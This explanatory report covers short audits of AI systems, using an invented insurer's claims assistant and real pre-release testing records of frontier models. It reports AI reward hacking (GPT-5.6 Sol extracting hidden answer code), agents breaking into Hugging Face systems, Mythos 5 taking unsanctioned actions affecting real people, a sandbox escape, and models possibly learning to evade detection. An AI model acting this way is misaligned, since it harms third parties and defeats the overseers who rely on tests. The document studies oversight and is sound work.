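| Two handlers decide every refusal; the second sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision | Head of claims handling | Before the first claim | Demonstration on old claims |
| A handler opens the bills behind every recommended payment, to catch hidden instructions | Head of claims handling | Before the first claim | Log of bills opened |
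| The scan reader's vendor agrees not to train models on customers' claims | Purchasing manager | Before the first claim | Signed contract change |
| The live system uses the tested model, prompt and libraries, all pinned | Lead engineer | Launch day, then daily | Matching hashes |
| Only four people can edit the policy store, down from 40 | Legal department | 22 January | List of permissions |
| Engineers correct the wrong "refuse" labels and retrain the model | Lead engineer | 26 March | Corrected file and a new version for testing |

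If an owner misses one of the first four deadlines, the trial does not start. A missed later deadline suspends it.

### What the audit report must contain

A reader who was not at the meeting should be able to work out what the auditors examined and how far to trust the result. For the insurer, the main entries are:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Version | Hashes of the model and libraries; prompt and policy store as of day 3; scan reader version unknown, because the vendor would not disclose it |
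| Scope | Home claims, from scanned form to the handler's decision |
| Time and access | Three internal auditors, 30 person-days; full access to the model, inputs and outputs only for the scan reader |
| Tests done | 500 recent claims, 40 planted mistakes, 40 bills with hidden instructions, checks of data and components |
| Tests skipped | Energy use, copyright, and nearly all of the base model's training text |
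| Findings | Criterion, evidence, consequence and severity for each |
| Confidence | How sure the auditors are of each finding, and why |
| Conditions | The table of owners, dates and proof |
| Expiry | 9 April, or earlier if the system changes |

The severity of a finding is separate from the auditors' confidence in it. The auditors are certain that 40 people could edit the policy store, although this may never cause harm. Their finding on how many mistakes handlers catch matters much more, but they are less sure of it because they planted only 40 mistakes.

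Published reports often leave out this kind of context. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025. Only seven specified the access, computing power or time available to the evaluators. Three covered how the organisation chose its evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, mostly for people hired as a human comparison group. None stated what would make the results obsolete.

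The researchers scored how thoroughly the reports covered each topic but did not judge the quality of the tests. Readers cannot tell from a poor report whether the evaluation itself was good. The researchers propose an "audit card", a checklist that covers who the auditors were, what they examined and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts and used eight of the interviews. Several described tension between the time an evaluation needs and a company's wish to release its model quickly. One said that time and other resources are hard to measure when the situation is chaotic. Evaluators wanted guidance on timeframes in advance. Until such guidance exists, the researchers recommend reporting how long each evaluation took. They concede that thorough reporting also takes time, and there is little to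 spare in a ten-day audit. The insurer's auditors can save some time by filling in the table as they work.

### A machine-readable permit

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital permit that could stop software from running, which a signed report cannot do. Each system gets separate scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability. Every score must reach a threshold that depends on the country and the use.

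An approved system receives a digitally signed certificate that states its permitted use, any conditions and an expiry date, and includes a hash of the evidence. Regulators or insurers could revoke the certificate after a serious incident, an unapproved change or the discovery of bad evidence. Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme by refusing to cover uncertified systems.

The approval rule is mistaken in requiring high scores on every measure, including risk and externality. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and externality as the size of the effects on others, so high scores on these two are bad. A system with a risk score of 95 would pass that part of the test, and one with a score of 5 would fail. Reversing the two scales would fix this. Anyone who had tried the rule on a real system would surely have noticed the mistake, but Saparning reports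 no such trial. It also gives no formula for turning evidence, such as ten wrongful refusals in 500 claims, into a score.

Saparning claims that hashes would expose fake audits, but a hash computed from invented results would match perfectly.

The scheme would also give great power to whoever runs it. Saparning presents regulatory lock-in and "economic rents" (profits from controlling an indispensable certificate) as strategic advantages, but they give everyone else good reason for caution.

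The insurer can use the best part of the idea without a global scheme. Each morning, its software can check the model's hash against the approved one and the date against 9 April. If either check fails, all claims go to handlers as before.

### Problems that appear only in use

Tests before launch use old cases and people who are new to the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that after launch, inputs change, users adapt to the system's outputs, and people find uses that nobody planned. The insurer's 500 test claims came from repair firms that had never dealt with the assistant. Once firms learn that certain wording gets bills paid faster, more bills will contain it. Handlers may also check less carefully after a month without an obvious mistake.

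Live systems are harder to audit in one respect, because the auditor may not learn the right answer until an appeal weeks later, or may never learn it. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore treat a live audit as a statistical problem, in which the auditor uses incomplete data to estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, and someone intervenes if the risk gets too high. This requires a measurable limit, continuing access to data, and a way to correct the system without retraining it from scratch. They argue for this approach but do not test it on a company's live system.

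Even a measurable limit can be ambiguous. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict reoffending, had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Its developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, based on how reliable its predictions were for each group. The insurer could have the same dispute about two districts:

| | District A | District B |
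|---|---|---|
| Valid claims wrongly refused | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Refusals that were wrong | 20 of 200 | 20 of 80 |

The districts have the same figure in the first row, but a refusal in District B is two and a half times as likely to be wrong as one in District A. The risk committee should choose which measure to use before the trial.

### A threshold for stopping the trial

The trial will cover about 1,200 claims, so the 0.5% limit allows six wrongful refusals. The insurer should switch the assistant off at the seventh, because the trial will then exceed the limit even if every remaining claim is handled correctly.

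The number of wrongful refusals partly depends on luck. If the expected number is *m*, the chance of at least seven is approximately

1 − Σ e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!, summed from *k* = 0 to 6.

If second reviewers catch 60% of the remaining mistakes, *m* is about 3.8. If they catch none, it is 9.6. The same formula gives the results for other thresholds:

| Stop at | Chance of stopping if second review works | Chance of stopping if it does nothing |
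|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 96% |
| 7 | 9% | 84% |
| 9 | 2% | 62% |

Seven is a reasonable compromise. The insurer should also investigate if there are four in one month.

To get the count, a senior handler from outside the trial rereads every final refusal within a week. There should be about 40 a month, which take ten hours to reread. Relying on appeals would take less staff time, but it would miss everyone who was refused and didn't appeal.

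A single threshold for the whole trial also avoids the common statistical mistake of repeating a test without allowing for the extra false alarms. If each weekly test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good assistant would have a 49% chance of setting off at least one in 13 weeks. Vadlamani and colleagues recommend statistical methods designed for repeated checks.

Other problems need different triggers:

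| Problem | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's details appear in another's file | One case | Switch off immediately |
| The scan reader misreads amounts | Five of the 50 daily test scans | Switch off until engineers find the cause |
| Handlers miss planted mistakes | More than ten of 20 in a month | Investigate and retrain handlers |
| Appeals succeed more often in one district | Twice the rate elsewhere | Reread that district's refusals |

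Thresholds copied from larger systems may not work. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft monitor that raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. The trial will have about 19 claims a day, so a single failure would trigger the alarm.

An alarm helps only if someone knows how to respond to it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three NIST workshops in which participants complained that people did not know what to do about alarms and that trusted monitoring standards were lacking. For each trigger, the insurer should write a one-page plan that names the person who can switch the assistant off and a deputy, and lists the steps for returning claims to handlers. It should rehearse the plan before launch.

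### Logs, complaints and incident reports

The insurer's logs need to show what happened to a claim and what had changed in the system beforehand. They should include the details needed to answer an appeal and any changes to the model, prompt, permissions and policy store. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing logs so that unauthorised changes can be detected.

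Automatic monitoring misses many incidents. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the difference. But users were often the ones who noticed bad answers, and the insurer's customers know things about their roofs that aren't in any monitoring data.

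Each refusal letter should give the policy clause, mention the assistant's part in the decision and explain how to appeal to someone who was not involved. The insurer should record successful appeals by district and system version.

The first incident report should describe what the system did and leave the causes for later. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, the reporter marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and adds follow-up reports as the facts emerge. The insurer should also record near misses, such as a wrongful refusal that only the second reviewer caught. Many official definitions of an AI incident exclude near misses.

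The EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The assistant is not a high-risk system, so these deadlines do not apply to it. But if it leaks personal data, the insurer generally has 72 hours under the GDPR to notify the data protection authority.

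### Changes that end the approval

The approval covers the system the auditors examined. A significant change ends it for the affected parts, and the insurer must repeat the relevant tests before using the new version:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Fresh claims, differences between groups, severe failures |
| New source of data, such as claims from another insurer | Origin, labels and format; then the whole assistant |
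| New tool, such as permission to issue payments | Permissions, hidden instructions and the risk tier |
| New users, such as call-centre staff | Whether those people catch planted mistakes |
| New scan reader version | The 50 test scans, then a sample of whole claims |

An urgent security fix cannot wait for another ten-day audit. The engineers can install it, run 100 saved claims through the assistant the same day, and send any changed recommendations to the auditors. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), the record of every new release should include the reason for the release, an updated evaluation, and an explicit approval that links the release to the previous version.

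On 9 April the executive must decide again. Suppose the trial ends with four wrongful refusals in 1,200 claims. The true rate could be between 0.13% and 0.85%, or 5 to 34 wrongful refusals a month at full volume. Even this good result would not prove that a full launch stays within the limit of 20. The executive could approve another three months on 30% of claims. If the error rate stayed the same, the two trials together would narrow the range to between 8 and 22 a month. But if the engineers switch to the retrained model in April, the insurer can't combine the results, because the first trial tested a different system.

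## What short audits find and what they miss

The insurer's auditors found several serious problems in ten days, but the example is invented, so it is not evidence that real short audits work. Companies that deploy AI seldom publish their audits, so the best public records of hurried checks come from outside tests of the leading AI models just before release.

Those tests differ from a deployer's audit. An outside tester usually looks for dangerous abilities in a single model, such as hacking, without knowing who will use it or for what. The insurer's auditors know the task, the users and the limit of 20 wrongful refusals a month. They can watch handlers at work, and the executive can restrict the launch to 10% of claims. So the number of faults outside testers find is a poor guide to how many the insurer's auditors would find. But both groups run short of time and access, and the public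 records are useful on those points.

Similar records from deployers would be good to have. Miriam Vogel, head of the non-profit EqualAI, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy it.

### How much time outside testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes test periods from evaluators' reports and from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. An AI model did the research for the post, with spot checks and corrections. The table combines some of these entries with later cases. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.

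| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days; no formal assessment |
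| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | METR's report gives no length |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Reportedly none |

The table can't show a typical test period because many developers never disclose one. An evaluator with seven days of access also may not spend all seven testing, and the tested version may differ from the released one. METR, for example, had a week with an earlier version of GPT-4.5.

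Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release, and has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Giving no assessment was better than giving a weak one, because nobody could mistake it for approval.

Two documents from 2025 suggest a longer minimum. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations, describes the same period as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. AEF-1's wording leaves more room for argument, because a developer could claim that an update like Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, isn't substantially novel.

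GPT-5's test period is the only one in the table that comes close to this minimum. METR received a version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release on 7 August, but shared preliminary results on the 17th working day. The UK institute had Opus 4.6 for 15% of the recommended minimum time.

The insurer's auditors have half of the code's 20 days. The code doesn't apply to them, and 20 days might not be right for a claims assistant, which has a much narrower use than a general-purpose model.

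### Testers' accounts from July 2026

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so they may not be able to test for all of the time they are given.

Good tests are also becoming more expensive. The company EquiStamp was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

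Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable model can do harm before its public release. Deployers can also test early. The insurer's auditors, for example, could have tested the handlers months earlier with a rough version of the assistant.

Outside testers may also get no access before a model's release. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it first. The institute could still examine the model later, but its findings could not influence the safeguards before launch, as its earlier findings had.

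Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cites unnamed sources in Politico for this. By 11 October, the US government had reportedly dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

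Deployers who rent a model can have trouble testing it too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate the public version of Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to an older, weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. An insurer might hesitate for the same reason to submit test claims that contain customers' details.

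### Access without a firm answer

Access to a model doesn't guarantee a useful measurement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final version, a version with safeguards removed, and the model's unedited reasoning. It tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it treats these attempts:

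| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks, but it relied partly on the long-term trend and test scores from OpenAI. The cheating was itself an important finding, which METR could report without a precise measurement.

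### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed account of a short outside investigation is about an incident rather than a launch. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

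The investigation was planned for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5–6 August to answer questions about the data and run more experiments, and on 15–16 August to look at more complete records, bringing the total to six days.

They had agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, and any collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

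Many other questions were out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were effective. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded a later compromise of its own systems.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, a copy of the agents' main message board, and roughly $400,000 of free computing. METR took no payment. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

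The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. In return, the investigators could say whether the cuts mattered. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where marked in the text.

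These arrangements let the investigators identify the models involved, although they could not rule out a small contribution from other models. They could also check how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. But they could not tell the public whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, because that was outside the agreement.

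The additional four days clearly helped. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. These were a poor basis for estimating how many agents took no part. On the third visit, the investigators got a much larger set that covered nearly all the agents that had used the message board. They also learned that a label they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name. Because they got more time and more data together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

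The investigators could not read everything, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made some serious mistakes. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, so this was an extreme case of the problem Ghanem and Al-Bander describe, in which an auditor's tools are too closely related to the system under audit.

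### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop frontier models. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What the auditors use | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model; selected documents; a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
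| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal records, wider interviews and some access to the model's workings | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models, records and staff | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

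An AAL-1 audit can detect dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, and basic failures of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a suitable conclusion: in three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This is much weaker than saying the system can't. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

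A time-limited audit can't reach the higher levels just by adding staff. At AAL-2, the auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves over several months, partly by repeating the company's tests. They also check that the model they examined is the one the company uses. At the insurer, 30 auditors could do 30 person-days of work in one day, but they would not see whether handlers become careless after a month.

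The claims assistant's audit doesn't fit neatly into the levels, which Brundage and colleagues did not design for insurers. The auditors had the model's weights and could interview anyone in the claims department. They also planted old mistakes in the handlers' queue and found a gap between the insurer's assumptions and its practice, which an AAL-1 audit would often miss. But ten days is even shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit, so they should claim "limited assurance" at most.

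### Common faults and rare ones

The best argument for a short audit is that it can catch the worst everyday faults. The arithmetic from the model tests supports this. For the insurer's 4,000 claims a month, it gives these chances of seeing a fault at least once:

| How common the fault is | Cases in a year | Chance of seeing it in 500 claims | In 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 claims | 960 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
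| 1 in 200 | 240 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48 | 39% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 5% | 10% |

The auditors are almost certain to see a fault that affects one claim in 50. They will probably miss one that affects 48 customers a year, and doubling the sample still leaves a 37% chance of missing it. These figures hold only if the auditors recognise the fault when they see it.

Outside tests of leading models do find faults. For example, a partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a weakness in its isolated test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated low severity. But published findings don't show how much the testers missed.

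Serious problems can also come to light after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, rated the risk from misalignment as very low. METR, the UK institute and the company Andon Labs had all tested the model. On 4 August the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The institute had turned on internet access for the exercise, and the model's usual hacking safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

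If the true rate of this behaviour is nine in 43 and runs are independent, ten runs of the same exercise would have a 90% chance of showing it at least once. More repetitions of other tests would not necessarily have revealed it. If nobody ran such an exercise before release, the testing mainly lacked variety. A short audit therefore needs several different kinds of test, even if this means fewer repetitions of each.

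### Documents that would not otherwise exist

Short audits also make organisations produce evidence. At OpenAI, the investigators pointed out gaps in the data after the second visit, and OpenAI compiled a more complete set. At the insurer, asking for the risk tolerance might prompt the committee to agree on one.

Documents written just to satisfy the auditors can still be useful. If a monitoring plan written overnight names someone who can switch the assistant off, that person can still do so in March. The auditors can welcome the plan without giving the insurer credit for past practice.

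### When a short audit is worse than none

Short audits are better than nothing only if they don't make managers less careful.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a serious hidden fault, and a short audit would catch 60% of such faults. If the auditors find nothing, the chance that a fault remains is:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

The clean result is good news, but the risk is still nearly half what it was. Now suppose that without an audit, a cautious executive would have tried the assistant on only 10% of claims, while a clean audit would persuade the same executive to launch it on all of them. If the insurer fixes every fault the auditors find, the expected harm over the first three months, as a share of what the fault would do at full volume, is:

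No audit, limited trial: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Clean audit, full launch: 0.10 × 0.40 × 1 = 4%

In this example, a full launch after an audit carries four times the expected harm of an unaudited trial. The audit would have to catch 90% of serious faults to make the two equally safe. The simplest remedy is to do both the audit and the trial, as the insurer did.

Clear warnings also help readers avoid overestimating what an audit shows. METR told readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded its system card to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Such warnings are easily lost when someone shortens a report to "independently tested", so the limits belong in the first sentence of the conclusion.

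### Relying on the company's goodwill

Outside testers usually have no right to examine a model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why test periods are short and access is limited.

METR is unusually open about the pressure on its work. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two informally understood that the review was only for confidentiality, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. After the six-day investigation, METR also acknowledged that it knew its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its substantive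 conclusions.

That investigation was also much better because OpenAI invited investigators back when it didn't have to. A company with something to hide would be less willing to do this, so the most cooperative companies will probably get the most thorough outside checks. The insurer's auditors have more power inside their own company, where they report to the board and can insist on seeing records. But they depend on the scan reader's vendor to cooperate, much as METR depended on OpenAI.

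### A bias towards quick tests

A short deadline favours tests that are ready to run. The UK institute could do some work on Opus 4.6 in three working days, but Apollo gave no formal assessment because it would have had to develop new experiments. The published results are therefore weighted towards questions that testers already knew how to investigate.

Some important questions take longer to answer than any pre-release test allows. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. If a later model shows less bad behaviour, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which through traditional pre-deployment testing, because distinguishing the two requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

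The insurer has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its auditors can count wrongful refusals in a few days, but judging whether thousands of old decisions were fair would take far longer. They can honestly list the fairness question as unexamined, but that leaves it unanswered. The executive could require an answer before expanding the trial, which would give someone three months to find one.

### The missing miss rate

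No study appears to have measured how many faults a rapid AI audit misses, so nobody can say whether the 60% in the earlier calculation is too high or too low, or how much a second week of work would improve it.

A good study would plant known faults in a realistic system and have several teams audit it, some for 10 days and others for 40. Sheshadri and colleagues did part of this by giving models hidden behaviours, but their investigators were AI agents and the study did not compare audits of different lengths. Goyal and colleagues varied access and queries, but not the time. The closest comparison from real enforcement may be New York's, where state auditors found far more potential violations of the hiring law than the city had, but they were checking legal compliance.

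Deployers could help by recording every serious fault that appears after launch and asking whether the auditors could have found it earlier. This would still miss faults that nobody noticed in use, a common difficulty with audits of live systems.

The insurer can make a rough estimate sooner. Suppose two auditors separately check the same 200 training claims. One finds 12 faults and the other finds ten, with six on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, so perhaps each fault has a 50% chance of ending up on the second list. The estimated total is:

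12 × 10 / 6 = 20 faults

Together the two auditors found 16 faults, which suggests that about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because obvious faults tend to appear on both lists and make the auditors look more thorough than they are. The method also can't count faults that neither auditor would recognise, such as a well-disguised backdoor.
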